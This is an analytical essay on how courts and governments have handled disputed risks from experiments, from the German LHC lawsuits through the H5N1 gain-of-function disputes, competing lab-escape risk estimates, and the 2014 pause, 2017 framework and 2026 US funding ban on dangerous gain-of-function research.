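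According to the press report *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), the judges dismissed a woman's complaint because she could not coherently explain how the disaster would happen, and added that the large majority of scientists considered the experiments safe.

### The minority view

The woman also complained that the government had adopted the majority view of physicists without checking it. The judges answered that the state must consider every tenable scientific finding but does not have to follow every opinion. The government weighs the competing views, and courts check only whether it has done so properly, because they cannot settle a scientific controversy.

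They added that an unrefuted theory does not by itself create a reasonable doubt. As they understood the documents in the case, even the physicists who thought a disaster possible claimed only that their models had not been disproved, and those models depended on many uncertain assumptions. Most experts thought the assumptions impossible. In August 2008, for example, KET, a committee representing German particle physicists, had ruled out any black hole that could swallow the Earth (*Der LHC ist sicher*, 2008).

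The description fits Rössler, who complained to Science 2.0 that CERN had not disproved his theory. It is less fair to Plaga, who had calculated how much energy a black hole might release and suggested precautions. The judges summarized only the documents they had and do not appear to have examined his paper. The paper would not have helped the woman much, because Giddings and Mangano had already found a serious error in its central calculation.

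The judges' point about refutation is logically correct, but it applies to both sides. If CERN had relied only on Hawking radiation and not on the evidence from white dwarfs, the majority would also have been defending an untested theory.

The judges accepted that the majority could be wrong, describing scientific knowledge as the latest state of "unrefuted possible error", always open to correction by new experience. But they held that the government may rely on knowledge that has proved itself so far, and that deciding how much uncertainty to accept in research is a political responsibility.

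The German courts did not have to decide whether the duty to protect covers dangers created by an international organization, a question that could have been a serious obstacle to the complaints. CERN had 20 member states at the time, each with one vote, and its Council normally decides by simple majority. A victory would have required Germany to propose an energy limit, which at least ten other states would then have had to support. In the American suit, the appeals court treated the US government's lack of control over CERN as a reason to dismiss the case.

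### The later ruling in Münster

After the complaint failed, the case continued in the lower courts, and in October 2012 the higher administrative court in Münster rejected the woman's claims again. By then the collider had been running at high energy for more than two years. The judges found no evidence that CERN's work endangered the public. AFP's *German woman fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2012) quotes them as saying there was no objective reason to doubt CERN's safety reports and that the woman had presented no conclusive evidence against them.

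This is the closest any of these courts came to ruling on the danger itself. The judges relied heavily on CERN's own reviews, although there was some German work to compare them with. Lübbert had concluded in his paper for parliament's research service that there was in all likelihood no concrete danger, and he had completed a revised version three days before the first ruling in Cologne. But he too had to rely largely on specialists' calculations.

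Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says* reported that a Swiss court had also rejected the woman's case. This is probably a misunderstanding of the AFP story the article cites, which mentions an earlier attempt "to stop the work of CERN in Switzerland" but says it was made at the constitutional court in Karlsruhe, Germany.

### Whether the standard asks too much

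A person without scientific training could hardly meet the German standard alone, because it requires understanding the safety case, answering it at a professional level and not contradicting established physics. The Constitutional Court also refused the complainant legal aid and a court-appointed lawyer because her complaint had no prospect of success. Someone with a valid warning but no money or expert allies might never get far enough in court to prove it.

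But a complainant can rely on a scientist's argument. Robert Sinsheimer had given opponents of recombinant DNA a mechanism that biologists could investigate, and Plaga had given opponents of the LHC a calculation that other physicists could check. Giddings and Mangano could find the mistake in Plaga's work because he had given a specific formula and number. A layperson who presented such a paper, together with a reply to its critics, could meet much of the standard without doing any physics.

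Requiring a checkable mechanism is also better for outsiders than the alternatives, because it at least directs attention to what the objector is saying. If officials judged warnings by the eminence of the people making them, an unknown scientist with a good argument would lose to a famous one with a poor argument. Judging warnings by expected loss alone would favor the most extravagant claim.

The judges were inconsistent about how well a complainant had to explain the way the experiment could cause a disaster. At one point they asked for at least a hypothetically conceivable connection between the two. Elsewhere they required a professional level of argument that fits the field's accepted background knowledge. The lower requirement would allow almost any claim, since a black hole swallowing the Earth is conceivable. The higher one could exclude a correct warning from someone who had discovered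 that the accepted knowledge was wrong. A reasonable compromise would let objectors challenge an accepted idea, provided they explain why the evidence for it is mistaken.

This standard is poorly suited to model error. Ord and colleagues argued that most of the risk from an experiment may come from an unnoticed mistake in the safety argument. Nobody can describe how an unknown mistake would lead to disaster, so the possibility counts as residual risk under the German rule. The rule is understandable, because every experiment carries some risk of this kind and a court could not use it to single out one for a ban. But the rule leaves the government with little legal incentive to look for the mistake.

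The constitutional judges had said that the government must exhaust the available sources of knowledge, but they did not ask whether anyone independent of CERN had checked the safety reports in enough detail. Without deciding any physics, they could have asked who chose the five physicists who reviewed the 2008 report for CERN, what those physicists had recalculated and whether they had seen Plaga's objection. Johnson wanted courts to ask questions of this kind, and a complainant could raise them without knowing how a black hole grows.

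## Bird flu experiments and the funding pause, 2011 to 2017

Critics of gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties, could easily provide the kind of coherent account of a disaster that the German judges had asked for in the collider case. A laboratory could make a deadly flu virus more contagious, and a worker could catch it without noticing and spread it to others. Flu has caused pandemics before, and laboratory workers sometimes infect themselves. The dispute was about how likely such an accident was and whether the experiments were worth the risk.

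### The ferret experiments

H5N1, a bird flu virus, first infected people in Hong Kong in 1997. In the early 2000s about 60 percent of known patients died, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). Nearly all had caught the virus from birds, because it does not spread easily between people, and virologists disagreed about whether it ever could.

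In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his group had produced an H5N1 virus that spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers often use ferrets as a substitute for humans. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo, got a similar result with a hybrid of H5N1 and a human flu virus. NIH had paid for both projects, as *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* explains. Supporters hoped the results would help health officials recognize dangerous changes in wild viruses before a pandemic began.

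Fouchier called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Paul Keim, who chaired the US government's biosecurity board, said he could not think of a scarier pathogen. *A Plea for Caution*, published in February 2012, argued that the virus offered a limited benefit in an unlikely situation, but was fairly likely to escape eventually and could then kill millions.

The results were less frightening than the first accounts suggested. Fouchier's virus spread less readily than ordinary seasonal flu, and none of the six ferrets that caught it through the air died. But six animals are too few to show that the virus was mild, since a death rate as high as 46 percent would be compatible with that result. All six ferrets that received a large dose directly died.

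### The dispute over publication

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee that advises the US government, reviewed both papers before publication. In December 2011 it recommended that *Science* and *Nature* print the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day moratorium on such experiments. It was voluntary, like the moratorium before Asilomar. The researchers later extended it, and it lasted about a year, according to Akst in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*.

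NSABB reversed its advice in March 2012, after the scientists revised their papers. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's and 12–6 to publish Fouchier's. Kawaoka's appeared in full in May and Fouchier's in June. Michael Imperiale, a board member, said Fouchier's original manuscript, which the board had relied on for its first decision, had led members to think, wrongly, that the virus was lethal when it spread through the air, and had not made clear that it spread less easily than seasonal flu.

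Withholding the details could have made the research harder to misuse, but it would not have prevented an accident in a laboratory that already had the virus. The board received the papers only after the experiments were finished. In February 2013 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, began reviewing similar H5N1 proposals before funding them. Klotz and Sylvester (2014) reported in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* that 22 virologists had written to *Science* and *Nature* in 2013 to announce their interest in making H7N9, another bird flu virus, spread through the air among mammals.

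### The Dutch export-licence case

The Dutch government tried to control Fouchier's paper through trade law. On March 7, 2012, the health minister told parliament that Fouchier needed an export permit to send detailed information about the virus outside the European Union, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012). European rules restrict exports of goods and knowledge that have both civilian and military uses, but exempt basic scientific research.

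Fouchier at first refused to apply for an export licence. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) notes that he risked up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000 if he published without one. He applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in April. The Erasmus Medical Center then sued to establish that scientists did not need one.

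In September 2013 a Dutch district court ruled for the government. Similar H5N1 studies in the Netherlands would also need a permit, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. An appeals court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling in mid-2015 without deciding whether the government had been right. It held that the lower court should not have taken the case, because Fouchier had already applied for and received a licence. A scientist who wanted a ruling on the principle would apparently have had to refuse to apply and risk prosecution.

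### The accidents of 2014 and the two camps

In June 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, sent live anthrax bacteria to another laboratory, believing they were dead. In July, researchers at the Food and Drug Administration found forgotten vials of live smallpox virus in a cold room. *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes both lapses. The CDC also disclosed that one of its laboratories had shipped a flu sample without realizing it contained a dangerous bird flu virus. These accidents showed that prominent government laboratories could lose track of deadly organisms, though none involved gain-of-function research.

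On July 14, a group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group issued a statement in Massachusetts warning that creating highly transmissible new strains of dangerous viruses "poses substantially increased risks", according to ZNetwork's *An Accident Waiting to Happen*. The group, whose leading members included the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, wanted such work curtailed until its risks and benefits had been assessed objectively. Later that month another group, Scientists for Science, replied that researchers could study dangerous pathogens safely and that the work was essential for preventing and treating disease. Its supporters included Fouchier and Kawaoka.

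Both sides of the bird flu dispute included many well-known specialists, so officials could not simply follow the majority. In the collider disputes, only a few physicists had questioned a safety case that most of their field accepted. Virologists who defended the bird flu experiments often depended on funding for this kind of work. Many critics were epidemiologists and biosecurity experts who would lose little if it stopped, but who also had less experience running the laboratories.

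US laboratories filed 639 reports of releases of dangerous pathogens and toxins from 2004 to 2010, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013). Eleven reports involved infected workers, none of whom died or infected anyone else. Critics of the flu experiments could cite the infections, and supporters the lack of spread. But most of these pathogens do not spread between people as easily as flu, so the record is better evidence of how often workers become infected than of what would happen after a worker caught flu.

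### The October 2014 pause

On October 17, 2014, the White House announced a pause in new government funding for some gain-of-function research. The pause covered projects that might reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air (U.S. Government, 2014). SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses. Researchers could still study natural strains unless the tests were likely to make the strains more dangerous.

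According to a list of questions and answers from the U.S. Government (2014), work under existing government contracts had to stop, but the government could only ask scientists with existing grants to pause voluntarily. The head of a funding agency could exempt research that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security. Lipsitch called the pause "really excellent news" in Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*, which also reported that many researchers were unsure how to proceed.

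NIH first identified 18 projects that the pause might affect. By December it had exempted seven, including all five that used mice to study MERS, according to NPR (2014). Scientists may need to adapt a virus to mice before they can test drugs on the animals, so the pause's broad definition covered some useful work that posed much less risk to people. The pause ultimately halted 21 projects, ten of which received exemptions, five for flu and five for MERS, according to TheBlaze (2017), which cited the New York Times.

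### Two estimates of the same risk

During the pause, Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, published *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014) to show that the risk could be assessed numerically. Their calculation started with the accident record. Four of the 11 infected workers had been in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second highest of four containment levels. The record covered an average of 292 laboratories for seven years, or 2,044 laboratory-years, so four infections meant a rate of about 0.2 percent per laboratory per year. The true rate for level 3 was probably higher, because the total also included laboratories at other levels.

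They then needed the chance that one infected worker would start a pandemic. One computer simulation had put it at 10 to 20 percent, and simpler models had given anything from 5 to 60 percent. Using the wider range,

0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001, and 0.002 × 0.60 = 0.0012,

or about 0.01 to 0.1 percent per laboratory per year. Past flu pandemics had infected 24 to 38 percent of the world's population, then about 7 billion. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that between 1 and 60 percent of infected people would die, so the death toll would be between

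0.24 × 7 billion × 0.01 ≈ 17 million, and 0.38 × 7 billion × 0.60 ≈ 1.6 billion.

The published estimates of the death toll ranged from 2 million to 1.4 billion, and the expected loss ranged from 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. The 2 million figure seems to be a slip, because it does not fit the inputs or the lowest expected loss. A toll of 17 million would give an expected loss of about 1,700 deaths per laboratory-year.

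They also calculated the risk from the record of NIH's own level 3 laboratories for infectious diseases, which had three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about one for every 100 full-time workers per year. This rate raised the estimated chance of a pandemic to between 0.05 and 0.6 percent for each full-time worker per year.

Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, replied that his laboratory was much safer than an average one. His staff handled the virus through gloves fitted to airtight cabinets, worked in pairs with animals, and had vaccinations against H5N1. They would take an antiviral drug after any possible exposure and go into quarantine. He also noted that none of the 11 recorded infections involved a virus. He therefore started with a rate of less than one infection per 70,000 worker-years and reduced it for each precaution:

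1.4 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.1 × 0.35 × 0.2 ≈ 10⁻⁷ per worker per year.

The three reductions are for the equipment and training, the vaccine and the drug. Fouchier also reduced the chance that an infection would spread. Starting from the same upper figure of 60 percent, he got

0.60 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 3 × 10⁻⁵.

Ten people had access to the laboratory, so the annual risk was 10 × 10⁻⁷ × 3 × 10⁻⁵ = 3 × 10⁻¹¹, or one escape every 33 billion years. The table compares the two estimates for one laboratory in one year.

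| Input | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Starting chance of an infected worker | 0.2% | 0.014% |
| Airtight cabinets, training and other precautions | No adjustment | Divide by 10 |
| Vaccination | No adjustment | Divide by about 3 |
| Antiviral drug after exposure | No adjustment | Divide by 5 |
| Starting chance that an infection spreads widely | 5–60% | 5–60% |
| Vaccinated and treated worker sheds less virus | No adjustment | Divide by 100 |
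| Quarantine | No adjustment | Divide by 100 |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | No adjustment | Divide by 2 |
| Resulting annual risk | 0.01–0.12% | 2.5 × 10⁻¹² to 3 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million, of which the different starting rates account for only a factor of 14. The largest part, a factor of 10,000, comes from Fouchier's assumptions that a vaccinated and treated worker would shed 100 times less virus and that quarantine would cut the risk by another factor of 100. He based the quarantine figure on the worker meeting at most one person instead of about 100. He acknowledged that nobody knew how much the cabinets and other precautions helped, but thought a factor of 10 was a conservative estimate.

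In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) called the factor of 10 arbitrary. From clinical studies, they estimated that prompt treatment and vaccination would make a patient only about five to eight times less infectious. They added that many workers in the accident record had already received vaccines or drugs, so Fouchier was partly counting the same protection twice. They also noted that, by a standard statistical rule, a record of no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a rate of up to three in 2,044, or 0.15 percent, which is almost as high as their original figure.

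The more serious weakness is that Fouchier's drug, treatment and quarantine precautions help only if somebody notices the exposure. Together they reduce his estimate by a factor of 5 × 100 × 100 = 50,000. If workers overlook one exposure in 100 and these measures then give no protection, the combined reduction falls to about 100, and the expected interval between escapes falls from 33 billion years to 66 million. If they overlook half of all exposures, the interval falls to about 1.3 million years. This assumption is pessimistic about the vaccine, which would still help, but investigators have been unable to find a direct cause for most laboratory infections.

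None of the precautions in Rotterdam would protect people elsewhere if a sample left the building by mistake. In the CDC's anthrax and bird flu accidents, and in a possible Ebola exposure that December, staff had removed dangerous material because they thought it was harmless. Fouchier's calculation left out such accidents, which account for most of the remaining danger. Ord and colleagues had warned about this kind of model error.

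Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate is probably too high for a laboratory like Fouchier's. They applied the record of ordinary laboratories to an unusually secure one and assumed that a virus adapted to ferrets would spread among people like pandemic flu. They conceded that the second assumption might be wrong, but pointed out that the claimed benefits depended on it too. If only a quarter of the viruses that spread among ferrets were dangerous to people, the risk would fall by three quarters, but health officials who used the experiments to look for dangerous wild viruses would also be wrong at least three times out of four.

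Fouchier also argued that natural flu pandemics occur about every 30 years, so the next one was far more likely to come from nature. Whether that is true depends on which estimate of laboratory risk is right. About 30 laboratories were doing such research, according to the biosecurity analyst Lynn Klotz, who also criticized Fouchier's figures (Klotz 2015). At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates, 30 laboratories would have a combined risk of 0.3 to 3.6 percent a year, and the upper figure is slightly higher than the natural rate. Klotz also doubted that all 30 were as careful as Fouchier's. Even if 29 were perfectly safe, a single laboratory with a risk of 0.01 percent a year would be expected to have an escape about every 10,000 years.

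Klotz argued in *Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019) that people make mistakes at about the same rate whatever the pathogen or biosafety level. If so, better equipment would reduce the risk by less than Fouchier assumed.

### The Gryphon study

Fouchier told NPR that a numerical comparison of risks and benefits would be "close to impossible" and that somebody would still have to make a judgment. NIH hired Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm in Maryland, to attempt the comparison. NSABB advised on the design, and NIH oversaw the contractor, according to NSABB (2016). This arrangement was more independent than the Brookhaven review, but NIH, which had funded the experiments, was also paying for the assessment.

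Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, told the board that the study took eight months and had three parts. Gryphon calculated the risk of accidents, made a partly numerical assessment of theft and other deliberate misuse, and assessed the benefits. It compared each kind of altered virus with the natural virus it came from, so it could identify which experiments added danger to a laboratory that already handled deadly viruses.

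Gryphon found that only some changes would make a virus much more dangerous than its natural form. Making a bird flu virus or a coronavirus more transmissible among mammals could greatly increase the risk if the virus also spread better among people. Other changes added little risk, and some helped manufacturers produce vaccines. The results supported a narrower policy than the 2014 pause, which had covered almost any increase in harm or transmissibility in three groups of viruses.

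Gryphon did not provide a reliable estimate of the total risk. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, explained that too much information about laboratory accidents was missing, so the firm had to measure risk in relative terms. A relative estimate might show that an altered virus is ten times more likely than a natural one to cause a pandemic, but that could mean a rise from one in a billion to one in 100 million, or from one in 1,000 to one in 100. Officials could therefore use the study to rank experiments but not to decide whether any was safe enough. Ritterson and Casagrande wanted governments to pay for research, much of it cheap compared with a pandemic, on how often people make mistakes in laboratories and how well precautions work.

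Other researchers took absolute figures from the report anyway. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* interpreted the report as suggesting that accidents with such research in the United States had a 0.002 to 0.1 percent chance of causing a pandemic each year. The paper doubled this chance to include deliberate misuse and quadrupled the result to include other countries, which gave 0.016 to 0.8 percent. The report had also suggested that laboratory outbreaks of natural flu viruses could kill between 4 million and 80 million people. With those tolls, the American accident risk alone would mean between 80 and 80,000 expected deaths a year. That range is too wide to settle whether the work is acceptable, although even 80 deaths a year is a lot for research whose benefits were in dispute.

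Outsiders had little time to check Gryphon Scientific's study before NSABB discussed it. In *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, Klotz (2015) complained of having less than a month to comment on about 1,000 pages. The commentary covers only the chapter on accidents.

### The 2017 framework

In May 2016 NSABB concluded that a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra review before the government funded it. The White House issued guidance to federal agencies in January 2017, and that December HHS adopted its own rules, which became known as P3CO ("potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight"). NIH lifted the funding pause the same day. The government had planned for the pause to last less than a year, but it lasted more than three.

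HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017) applied to pathogens that scientists had made more transmissible or more virulent. The modified pathogen also had to be likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and likely to cause serious illness or death. The framework did not cover natural pathogens, and it exempted surveillance and vaccine development.

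A funding agency such as NIH first checked a proposal's scientific merit. If it reasonably expected the work to create, transfer or use such a pathogen, it referred the proposal to a departmental group with expertise in fields that included biosafety, security, law and ethics. The group applied eight criteria:

1. Independent experts have found the research scientifically sound.
2. The pathogen is a credible source of a future pandemic.
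3. The potential benefits justify the risks.
4. No safer method could answer the same question equally well.
5. The researchers and their institution can do the work safely and respond to accidents.
6. They are expected to communicate the results responsibly.
7. The type of funding allows continuing oversight.
8. The research is ethically justifiable.

The framework set no numerical limit on risk, so the third criterion left reviewers to make the kind of judgment Fouchier had predicted. The fourth was easier to meet than it appears, because making a transmissible version of a virus may be the only way to find out whether that virus can become transmissible among mammals. Lipsitch and Inglesby had proposed a broader comparison, asking whether the same money would do more good if spent on other flu research, vaccines or surveillance. *The case against 'gain-of-function' experiments* (Lipsitch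 and Galvani, 2014) had likewise argued that safer approaches would be better for public health. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that such experiments had advanced scientific knowledge, but found no broad agreement on how far they had led directly to vaccines or treatments.

The group's advice did not bind the funding agency. The framework covered only research funded by HHS, although NSABB had asked the government to consider ways of overseeing such work regardless of who funded it. The dispute had started in 2011 over how scientists should publish dangerous results, and CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reported that some experts who welcomed the framework said it had not settled that question.

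The group reviewed only four projects before later policies replaced the framework, according to ASPR's *Research Reviews*, a public record kept by the HHS office that ran the process. Two were bird flu projects that the 2014 pause had interrupted. In 2018 the group found them acceptable with changes to reduce the risks and increase the benefits, and NIH released the money the following year. NIH referred the other two projects in 2019 and 2024. The group rejected their high-risk parts, and NIH did not fund those parts. According to GAO's 2023 report, however, the group approved the 2019 project with extra precautions, and NIH then chose a version that avoided the high-risk work.

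Four reviews in about seven years could mean that few scientists proposed such experiments or that agencies failed to refer them. GAO could not rule out the second explanation, because HHS had never defined when an agency should "reasonably" anticipate a dangerous result. Agencies therefore had considerable freedom to decide that projects they wanted to fund did not need the extra review. GAO recommended a clear standard in January 2023, but HHS had not adopted one by December 2025.

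## From the pandemic to the 2026 federal ban on dangerous gain-of-function research

Before 2020, the argument over risky virus experiments mostly involved virologists, epidemiologists and biosecurity specialists. The COVID-19 pandemic turned it into a national political issue. In July 2026 the US government banned federal funding for a broad category of these experiments, which it had previously reviewed case by case.

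### The dispute over the origin of COVID-19

Doctors first identified COVID-19 in Wuhan, China, where the Wuhan Institute of Virology was studying bat coronaviruses, partly with American money. Some people think the virus escaped from a laboratory, and others think it reached humans from wild or farmed animals.

Official assessments have not settled how the pandemic began. In 2023, four US intelligence agencies and the National Intelligence Council favored an animal origin, while the FBI and the Energy Department favored a laboratory accident. In January 2025, the CIA also favored a laboratory accident, with low confidence. That June, an expert group advising the World Health Organization found that the available evidence favored an animal origin, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not supplied the information the group wanted.

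Even if the pandemic began with a laboratory accident, gain-of-function research may not have caused it, because a worker can catch a natural virus from a sample. Almost all the American agencies thought nobody had engineered the virus. The American-funded studies in Wuhan had altered bat viruses only distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

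Those studies still damaged confidence in the existing rules. Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, reported that NIH kept funding gain-of-function work in Wuhan during the 2014 pause, and that the panel created in 2017 never reviewed it. NIH officials disputed that the work met the government's definition. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the New York Times that the debate over risky research intensified as politicians questioned the virus's origin. The dispute did not produce a reliable accident rate, but many people now believed that the kind of disaster whose risk Marc Lipsitch had tried to calculate in 2014 had already happened.

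The issue was still active when the new ban appeared. The next day, Anthony Fauci, who had led NIH's infectious disease institute during the pandemic, declined to answer dozens of questions at a Senate hearing, according to the Associated Press article *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious Senate committee hearing* (2026).

### The 2024 policy and Executive Order 14292

In May 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued a policy that merged the rules for work that could make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic with those for "dual-use" research, whose results could also help someone make a weapon. More experiments would need special review, but the funding agencies would still decide which ones qualified. Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller. He found it much clearer than the old guidance but was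 disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the experiments.

The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed OSTP to revise or replace it within 120 days. The order told agencies to end funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern, such as China, and countries with inadequate oversight. Similar research in the United States would stop at least until the new policy was ready. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that the order also called for a strategy on research without federal funding, which earlier policies had not covered.

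Two days later, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) announced that the agency would not accept new applications for such work. In June, a second NIH *Implementation Update* (2025) suspended existing projects and gave researchers until the end of the month to identify any that NIH had missed. NIH would consider no exceptions, unlike during the 2014 pause.

### Forty suspended projects

In July 2025 NIH suspended 40 projects. About half involved tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of an article in *Science*. Tuberculosis kills many people, but it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so scientists do not usually consider it a likely source of an explosive epidemic. Some of the other projects studied antibodies against deadly viruses and did not use pathogens.

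Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who had long campaigned against gain-of-function research, told Britschgi that the list left out dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu. He accused NIH's virology staff of failing to report them. NIH also blamed its staff. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces a statement in which NIH said that employees of its infectious disease institute had identified the relevant projects but then "inappropriately" shortened the list by deciding for themselves which ones were dangerous. A senior official ordered them to submit the full list.

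NIH had applied one definition and produced a list that seemed too broad to some experts and too narrow to others. The executive order's deadline for a permanent policy passed on September 2, 2025. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised NIH on the drafts, said the internal arguments were about how much the public would see and whether agencies could bypass the process on national security grounds.

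### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bears the date July 20, but the White House released it on July 28. It defines dangerous gain-of-function research in two parts. The research must seek, achieve or have a "substantial risk" of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

1. making a biological agent more harmful;
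2. disrupting a useful immune response to it, or making a vaccine less effective;
3. making it resistant to useful drugs or other measures, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated.

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". This requirement matters a great deal because the list alone covers much ordinary microbiology. A biological agent can be any microorganism that harms a living thing, so a virus that infects only bacteria seems to count. A scientist studying how bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic could easily produce the third outcome on the list.

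The policy defines significant consequences as substantial harm to an important area such as public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Its examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, and trade losses involving an important farm product, so a crop disease that killed nobody could qualify. The ban covers much more than the 2017 framework, which dealt only with possible pandemics.

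### Three levels of likelihood and no numbers

The policy has a second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, for work that "could potentially result in" one of the seven outcomes and cause significant consequences. An agency may fund this work after an independent board reviews it to make sure it is not in the prohibited category. Under the policy, an outcome is potential if experts would generally expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", but not if they would consider it possible and highly unlikely. The policy does not define "substantial risk". The table applies to experiments whose outcome could have significant consequences.

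| Experts' view of the listed outcome | Category | Federal funding |
|---|---|---|
| Possible but highly unlikely | Neither | Allowed |
| Non-trivial likelihood | Potential | Allowed only after independent review |
| Substantial risk, or the outcome is the aim or has already occurred | Dangerous | Prohibited |

These likelihoods apply to what happens inside the laboratory. A pandemic would also require the altered organism to escape and spread:

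P(pandemic) = P(dangerous organism) × P(escape and spread, given that organism).

Suppose an experiment has a one-in-ten chance of making a flu virus more transmissible. Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest estimate of the annual chance that such a virus would cause a pandemic is 0.12 percent, which would put the experiment's annual pandemic risk at 0.012 percent. Ron Fouchier's estimate for his own laboratory is 3 × 10⁻¹¹, which would put the risk at 3 × 10⁻¹². The policy would apparently treat the experiment the same way in either case, because it depends on the chance that the virus becomes more transmissible and on whether serious consequences *could* follow.

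The policy largely avoids the dispute over the odds of a laboratory accident. Officials can now refuse a project without first deciding how well gloves and quarantine work, but they have to agree on what counts as substantial. The policy also leaves open whether a lower likelihood is enough when the possible harm is greater, the principle the German constitutional court had adopted for nuclear reactors.

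### How a proposal would go through the system

Suppose a university team wants to adapt an animal coronavirus to mice to test a vaccine. NIH exempted similar work from the 2014 pause. Under the 2026 policy, the lead researcher must first decide whether the work falls into either category and attest to the answer in writing. The team is seeking the fifth outcome because it is deliberately changing which species the virus infects.

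If the adapted virus could cause significant consequences, the experiment is prohibited, however secure the laboratory is. Otherwise, the experiment belongs in neither category. A virus adapted to mice may well be less dangerous to people, but the researchers might not be able to show this before making it.

A cautious researcher would probably report the work as potential dangerous research. The process would then have five steps:

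1. The researcher and a university committee of at least five qualified members compare the risks and benefits before submitting the proposal.
2. If the funding agency is interested, they write a full assessment and a plan to keep the experiment out of the prohibited category, perhaps by using a weakened strain.
3. The independent board reviews these documents, normally within 90 days, and sends the agency a recommendation.
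4. If the agency funds the work, the university committee checks at least once a year that the team is following the plan.
5. If the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the researcher must stop immediately and notify the university and the agency within 24 hours.

It is unclear how the vaccine's benefits should count in this process. The policy's introduction rules out dangerous research "in any circumstance", but a footnote to the definition calls for weighing the benefits of medical countermeasures against the possible harm. A reviewer could therefore allow the mouse experiment based on the footnote or reject it based on the introduction.

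By definition, the plan is not for carrying out dangerous or potentially dangerous research, which adds to the confusion because agencies may fund potentially dangerous research after review.

### The review board, audits and penalties

According to Huxiu, NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, wrote in the Wall Street Journal that funding agencies could no longer grade their own work. This is only partly true, because the agencies set up the board and make the final funding decisions after receiving its advice. However, a single board will serve all of them, and it must publish its members' names, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and report on its recommendations every year. In an emergency, or for research critical to national security, an agency can request a faster review, within 30 days, but this procedure does not explicitly create an exception to the ban.

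Audits address a weakness in the 2017 system, which depended on agencies to refer risky projects for review. The board may now randomly audit up to 25 percent of researchers' statements that their work is not dangerous. The policy does not require any audits, and even auditing the full 25 percent would miss three out of four false statements.

Violators can lose their current funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. Every grant must also state that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay. That wording comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money obtained through false statements. A researcher can face penalties for lying and also for failing to recognize and report an unexpected dangerous result. Reporting too much only causes delay, so scientists have reason to send doubtful cases to the board or avoid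 the subject.

### What the ban leaves out

The policy prohibits federal funding for the research but does not ban the research itself. Institutions that receive federal life sciences money must report privately funded work in either category every year, but the policy only encourages them to prevent dangerous experiments funded by other sources. It encourages, but does not require, institutions without federal money to adopt similar oversight. According to a footnote, stopping all such research would require new legislation.

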